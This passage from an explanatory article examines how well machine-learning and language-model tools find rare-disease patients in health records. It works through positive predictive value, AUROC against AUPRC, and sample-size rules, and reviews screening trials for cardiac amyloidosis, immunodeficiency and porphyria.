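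Relying on the gap would also favour patients whom doctors have already examined thoroughly. With the simple comparison program, none of the 217 patients with one or two recorded symptoms had a large enough gap for endorsement, while about a quarter of those with more than 15 did.

### Patients whom nobody suspects

Patient D, the invented Fabry patient from earlier, had burning pain in the hands and feet for 24 years before the diagnosis. If a doctor had entered this symptom into RaDaR, the results might have included Fabry disease. But the doctor would first have had to consider a rare disease. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that DeepRare is mainly for patients who already suspect a rare disease, and describe only a preliminary attempt at screening.

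Models such as RarePT and TEDDY have a different task. They can use codes already in the record to calculate a risk for every patient in a hospital, including those nobody suspects of having a rare disease. But they cannot use a symptom that has no code.

The accuracy figures for the two kinds of system are therefore not comparable. The main tests of SHEPHERD, DeepRare and RaDaR included only patients with a rare disease, so they did not measure how often the systems would wrongly suggest a rare disease for someone with a common condition, such as ordinary diabetic kidney disease. In a general hospital population, nearly all patients would not have a rare disease.

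Searching a whole population with DeepRare would also be slow. Chen and colleagues found that it took five to ten minutes per case, so one copy of the program would need roughly 10 to 19 years to get through a million patients. A hospital could instead use a record model to select a small group and have a language model read the notes of only those patients. None of the studies discussed here tested that combination.

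## What an alert for a rare disease is worth

A model can rank patients well, as TEDDY did for many rare conditions, and still produce alerts that are nearly always wrong. In a whole population, people without a rare disease outnumber those with it by thousands to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct alerts.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alert

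Two figures describe a model's errors at a given cutoff. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of cases that the model finds, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose there are N people, r is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The model then flags N × r × s people with the disease and N × (1 − r) × (1 − c) people without it, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

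PPV = r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)].

The table applies this formula to a disease that affects 1 in 20,000 people and a model with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In the specialist clinic, 1 patient in 200 has the disease.

| | General population | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 40 | 40 |
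| Flagged, without the disease | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| PPV | 0.4% | 29% |

In the general population, the model flags about 10,040 people to find 40. In the clinic, it finds 40 with about 140 alerts.

The clinic figure is probably too high, because patients referred to a specialist often have symptoms like those of the disease, which makes them harder to tell apart from true cases. If specificity fell to 95%, the PPV would be 7%.

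The same calculation is quicker with odds, because an alert multiplies the odds of disease by s / (1 − c), which is 80 for this model. For half the alerts in the general population to be right, this factor would have to be about 20,000, which requires a specificity of 99.996% if sensitivity is 80%. Developers can raise specificity by raising the cutoff for an alert, but the model then detects fewer of the patients who have the disease.

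### What ten test cases can show

Developers can measure sensitivity only on people who have the disease. If a test set has ten cases and the model finds eight, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. In the general population above, the model might miss from 1 to 28 of the 50 patients. If the model finds 80 of 100 cases, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

Calibration is just as uncertain. Suppose the predicted risks in a test set add up to ten cases, and ten cases occur. The logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted cases has a standard error of about 1/√10, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.54 to 1.86. Ten cases are also too few to tell whether people with a predicted risk of 5% have a risk of 5% rather than 1%. This is a particular problem for models trained on balanced data, because their uncorrected predictions are far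 too high.

Training needs enough cases too. The statistician Richard Riley and colleagues have published widely used minimum sample sizes for regression models that predict risk. One of their rules limits overfitting:

n = m / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)].

n is the number of patients, m is the number of candidate predictors, and R² measures how much of the variation in the outcome developers expect the model to explain. S is usually set to 0.9, which allows overfitting to exaggerate the differences between patients' predicted log-odds by about 10%. For a rare outcome, this type of R² has a maximum far below 1. The table assumes 20 predictors and an R² of 15% of the maximum, a common default when developers have no better estimate.

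| Prevalence | Patients needed | Cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,400 | 241 |
| 1% | 11,200 | 112 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 140,000 | 70 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1,100,000 | 55 |

A model for a rarer disease needs fewer cases but many more people. The requirement also grows in proportion to the number of predictors, so a model that chooses among 1,000 codes would need 50 times as many cases as the table shows. Methods more flexible than regression usually need even more data.

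Another of the rules needs adapting for rare diseases. It requires enough patients to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points, but for a disease that affects 1 in 20,000 people, the formula gives a sample size of less than one patient.

### AUROC or AUPRC for rare outcomes

Researchers disagree about which measure of ranking to report when cases are scarce. Critics of AUROC argue that it can be nearly perfect even when the ranking is useless. Suppose a model ranks a million people, and all 50 patients come directly after 1,000 people without the disease. Each patient ranks above 99.9% of the people without the disease, so the AUROC is 0.999. But a doctor who tested the first 1,000 people would find no cases. The AUPRC reflects this failure, at about 0.025.

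The argument against AUPRC is that it changes with prevalence even when a model ranks patients equally well. *Screening for patients at risk for cardiac amyloidosis via electronic health records* (Spielvogel, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. Its model, Amylo-Detect, predicts which patients' hearts will absorb enough tracer on a bone scan to suggest cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which misfolded protein builds up in the heart muscle.

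| Patients | Share with a suggestive scan | AUROC | AUPRC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, before August 2020 | 1.5% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 14% |
| Vienna, later | 4.1% | 0.91 | 0.54 | 32% |
| Essen | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 39% |

The AUPRC was much higher in Essen than in the first Vienna group, although the AUROC was slightly lower. Relative to the prevalence, which is the AUPRC expected by chance, it was lower in Essen, at six times compared with about 20 times in Vienna. Neither the higher AUPRC nor the lower ratio shows that the model got better or worse at recognising the disease.

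AUPRC also gives most weight to the top of the list. With ten cases, moving the first case from second place to first raises the AUPRC by 0.05, while moving the last from 1,000th place to 999th raises it by about 0.000001. Both moves raise AUROC by the same amount. AUPRC's emphasis helps when tests are limited, but it can favour models that work best for groups in which the disease is more common or doctors record it more often.

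A hospital that knows how many patients it can test doesn't have to choose between the two measures. If it can test 200, the most useful figures are the number of cases among the model's 200 highest-ranked patients and the total number of cases.

### Cardiac amyloidosis: 24 cases in 50 tests

Few research teams have invited flagged patients in for testing. The clearest success is a New York study by Jain, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Detecting Transthyretin Cardiac Amyloidosis With Artificial Intelligence*, which looked for the form of cardiac amyloidosis caused by the protein transthyretin. This form is more common than doctors used to think, and drugs can now slow it. The model, ATTRACTnet, uses electrocardiograms, ultrasound measurements, age, sex, and codes for joint and tendon problems that often accompany the disease.

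ATTRACTnet gave 1,471 patients a score above the cutoff, and 256 of them met the trial's other criteria. These excluded, for example, patients who had already been tested and those with less than a year to live. Fifty patients had the test after they and their doctors agreed to it. Of these, 24 (48%) had the disease, and 21 started treatment within three months.

These results are interim, and the 95% confidence interval for the 48% is 35% to 62%, according to PACE-CME's summary for doctors, *Development, validation, and evaluation of AI model to detect ATTR-CM* (2026). Among patients whom doctors at the same hospitals chose to test in the usual way, 15% to 17% had the disease.

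The trial was not randomised, and 206 of the 256 eligible patients were not tested. If doctors agreed mainly to test the patients who seemed most likely to have the disease, the true share of eligible patients with it would be lower than 48%. But even if none of the other 206 had the disease, 9% of eligible patients did, which is a high yield for a screening programme.

The success owes a lot to screening only people who were at least 50 and had a thickened heart wall. ATTRACTnet's AUROC was only 0.82 at another hospital, and in the development data an alert multiplied the odds of disease by about seven. If an alert multiplied the odds by the same factor for a disease that affects 1 in 20,000 people, only about one alert in 2,900 would be correct.

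### Screening in general practice

MendelScan, a program from the British company Mendelian, searches general practitioners' records for many rare diseases. It uses rules that experts wrote for each disease instead of learning from patients' data. In *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* (2026), Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues, most of them from Mendelian, tested 42 sets of rules for 34 diseases on 39,655 diagnosed patients and two million randomly chosen people.

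The rules raise very few false alarms but miss most patients. Their median specificity was 99.9966%, median sensitivity 3.8% and median PPV 3.1%. With that sensitivity and specificity, searching a million people for a disease that affects 1 in 20,000 would find two of the 50 patients and raise about 34 false alarms.

Sensitivity before diagnosis is probably even lower, because the researchers also counted patients whom the program would have flagged only after diagnosis. These included most of the patients it found with Turner syndrome, in which a girl or woman lacks all or part of one X chromosome.

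The PPVs depend on uncertain estimates of prevalence. For Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects the heart and development, the PPV was 42% based on the published prevalence but 11% based on the share of patients with a diagnosis code for it. The gap could mean that many patients with the syndrome are undiagnosed, or that the published prevalence does not fit this population.

*Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool* (Buendia, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier pilot that applied MendelScan's rules for 76 diseases to the records of 68,705 people in England. The program flagged 227 people, of whom 18 already had the diagnosis. The company's doctors reviewed the records and kept 75 patients. The researchers sent reports on 36 of these patients to their GPs before the pandemic and a reorganisation interrupted the work.

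The GPs considered the suggested diagnosis reasonable for nine patients. Four had negative tests, two were waiting for a cardiologist's report, and the outcome for the other three, including one with suspected Fabry disease, is unknown. The pilot confirmed no new diagnoses, but it was too small to show whether the approach works.

*The CAPTURED trial* describes a larger, randomised study of rare-disease algorithms that started recruiting GP practices in January 2026 and runs until 2031. Groups of practices begin at different, randomly chosen times, so those still waiting serve as a comparison.

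### PheNet and immune deficiency

Common variable immunodeficiency (CVID) is a group of disorders in which the body makes too few working antibodies. It affects about 1 in 25,000 people. Johnson, Stephens and colleagues trained a model called PheNet to find people who have it (*Electronic health record signatures identify undiagnosed patients with common variable immunodeficiency disease*, 2024). About 3,200 patients at their hospital system in Los Angeles had a diagnosis code for an antibody deficiency, but an immunologist's review confirmed CVID in only 197.

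The researchers then ranked roughly 880,000 patients. An immunologist reviewed the records of the top 100 and of 100 people chosen at random, without knowing which group each record came from, and scored each from 1 (almost certainly not CVID) to 5 (definite). Johnson and colleagues describe 74% of the top group as highly probable cases.

That description is too generous, because it includes everyone with a score of 3 or more. Only 8% scored 5, and some of those may already have had a diagnosis from another doctor. About 10% of the random group scored 3, although 100 random people would almost never include a case.

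PheNet might also have shortened the wait for patients with a known diagnosis. Of 58 patients with at least a year of earlier records, it would have flagged 64% before their diagnosis, by a median of 244 days. This median is inconsistent with the abstract's claim that PheNet could have diagnosed more than half of patients at least a year earlier.

The 2024 study did not contact any patients, but doctors at several University of California hospitals have since followed up some of the patients PheNet flagged. After reviewing the 500 highest-ranked records, they arranged genetic sequencing and immune tests for 25 patients with suspected inherited immune disorders. They report about 20 people who had gone undiagnosed despite specialist care. This is encouraging, but it depended on expert review as well as PheNet. Reviewers at each hospital considered only about 15 patients' records suspicious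 enough to pursue, so the PPV of PheNet's alerts alone would be much lower.

### Acute hepatic porphyria: 17 tests, no cases

Acute hepatic porphyria is a group of inherited disorders that cause attacks of severe pain and nerve damage. About 1 person in 100,000 has symptoms, and diagnosis takes an average of 15 years. A urine test costs about $70, and there are treatments, so the disease is a good candidate for screening.

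Cohen, Chamberlin and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting rare diseases in electronic health records using machine learning*, trained a model to detect acute hepatic porphyria using the records of about 204,000 patients at a university hospital in Oregon. Of the 47 patients with the code for the disease's most common form, the researchers could confirm the diagnosis in only 30. One of the model's strongest predictors was initially cimetidine, a stomach drug that a local specialist prescribed for porphyria. The researchers removed it because patients received it as a result of their diagnosis, so it could not help find undiagnosed patients.

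The final model used 141 features. By the overfitting rule above, a model with that many features would need about 430 cases at this prevalence, over 14 times as many as the study had. Its AUROC was 0.775, and about 22,000 other patients scored in the same range as the 30 confirmed cases.

In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 100 highest-scoring patients whose records never mentioned porphyria. They judged that 22 might need a test and tried to arrange it. Six of these patients had died or moved away, three had doctors who thought the test inappropriate, and others did not reply or dropped out. Seven had the test, and all were negative.

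*Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data* (Bhasuran, Schmolly and colleagues, 2023) used records from two Californian university hospitals. One set of models predicted which patients with abdominal pain would be referred for porphyria testing. Another model, based on 72 cases and 347 patients with negative tests, predicted who would test positive.

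That model had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 90% on about 22 test cases. The reported PPV of 92% is inconsistent with these figures, because the formula gives 67% for this mix of patients. The PPV would be far lower among patients whom doctors have not chosen to test.

In past records, the researchers found that the models could have identified 71% of cases earlier, and that the average gain across all the cases examined was 1.2 years. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers had retrained the final models on all the data, including data from the same patients.

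They then selected patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of referral and a 50% predicted chance of testing positive. They contacted 372, but only ten completed the test, and all ten tested negative.

The researchers had expected to find 14 new cases if a fifth of the flagged patients took part. That implies about 70 undiagnosed patients in the whole flagged group, almost as many as the 72 known cases, which seems unlikely for such a rare disease. But ten negative tests are too few to show that the forecast was wrong. If 17% of flagged patients had porphyria, as the forecast implies, ten tests would all be negative about 15% of the time, compared with 60% if only 5% had it. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only a PPV above about 26%.

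A positive predictive value of 5% would still be very useful, because doctors would find one case for every 20 urine tests, at a cost of about $1,400. The ten volunteers may differ from the other 362 people. In some patients, the substances the test measures return to normal between attacks, so one negative sample may not rule out the disease.

### Harms and safeguards

Every false alarm takes time to review, even before anyone orders a test. In the MendelScan pilot, GPs needed 10 to 30 minutes to review each report. At that rate, reviewing the 10,040 alerts in the first example would take about 1,700 to 5,000 hours. Patients may also worry about a serious inherited disease they do not have, and some confirmatory tests are invasive.

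False alarms add up when a program looks for many diseases at once. Jordan and colleagues report that RarePT flagged 41% of UK Biobank participants for at least one rare diagnosis. A hospital that acted on every alert would have to investigate a large share of its patients.

The opposite danger is that doctors read too much into the absence of an alert. For the typical set of MendelScan rules, not being flagged lowers the odds of disease by only 4%, so a doctor who suspects a rare disease should not drop the suspicion because the program raised no alert. Some patients are also especially hard for a model to find because their records contain fewer of the referrals and tests it learns from. Bhasuran and colleagues point to people who cannot afford repeated visits and to young women whose pain doctors dismiss.

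Screening only people at higher risk is the most effective way to reduce false alarms. *INSIGHT Model*, for instance, describes a search for amyloidosis among 100,290 patients with heart failure. About 1% had suspected but unconfirmed amyloidosis, and about a fifth of the alerts identified one of these patients. But such a search misses patients with amyloidosis whose heart failure nobody has recognised.

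A cheap confirmatory test makes a low PPV easier to accept. Suppose all 10,040 people in the first example took a $70 test with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It would be positive for 38 people with the disease and about 100 without it, which would raise the PPV from 0.4% to 28%. Testing would cost about $18,000 per case found, or about $260,000 if the test cost $1,000.

Hospitals can judge these trade-offs only if developers report the number of alerts, the PPV at the prevalence in the population where the hospital will use the model, and separate results for rarer and more common diseases. The number of diagnoses also depends on how many flagged people accept a test. If only 2.7% took part, as in the Californian study, the model in the first example would lead to about one diagnosis among the 50 patients, not 40.

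Missed patients are harder to count. Even in the specialist clinic, testing 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged patients would find only about one case. It is cheaper to wait for new diagnoses and check whether the model had already flagged those patients, but this leaves out anyone doctors never diagnose.
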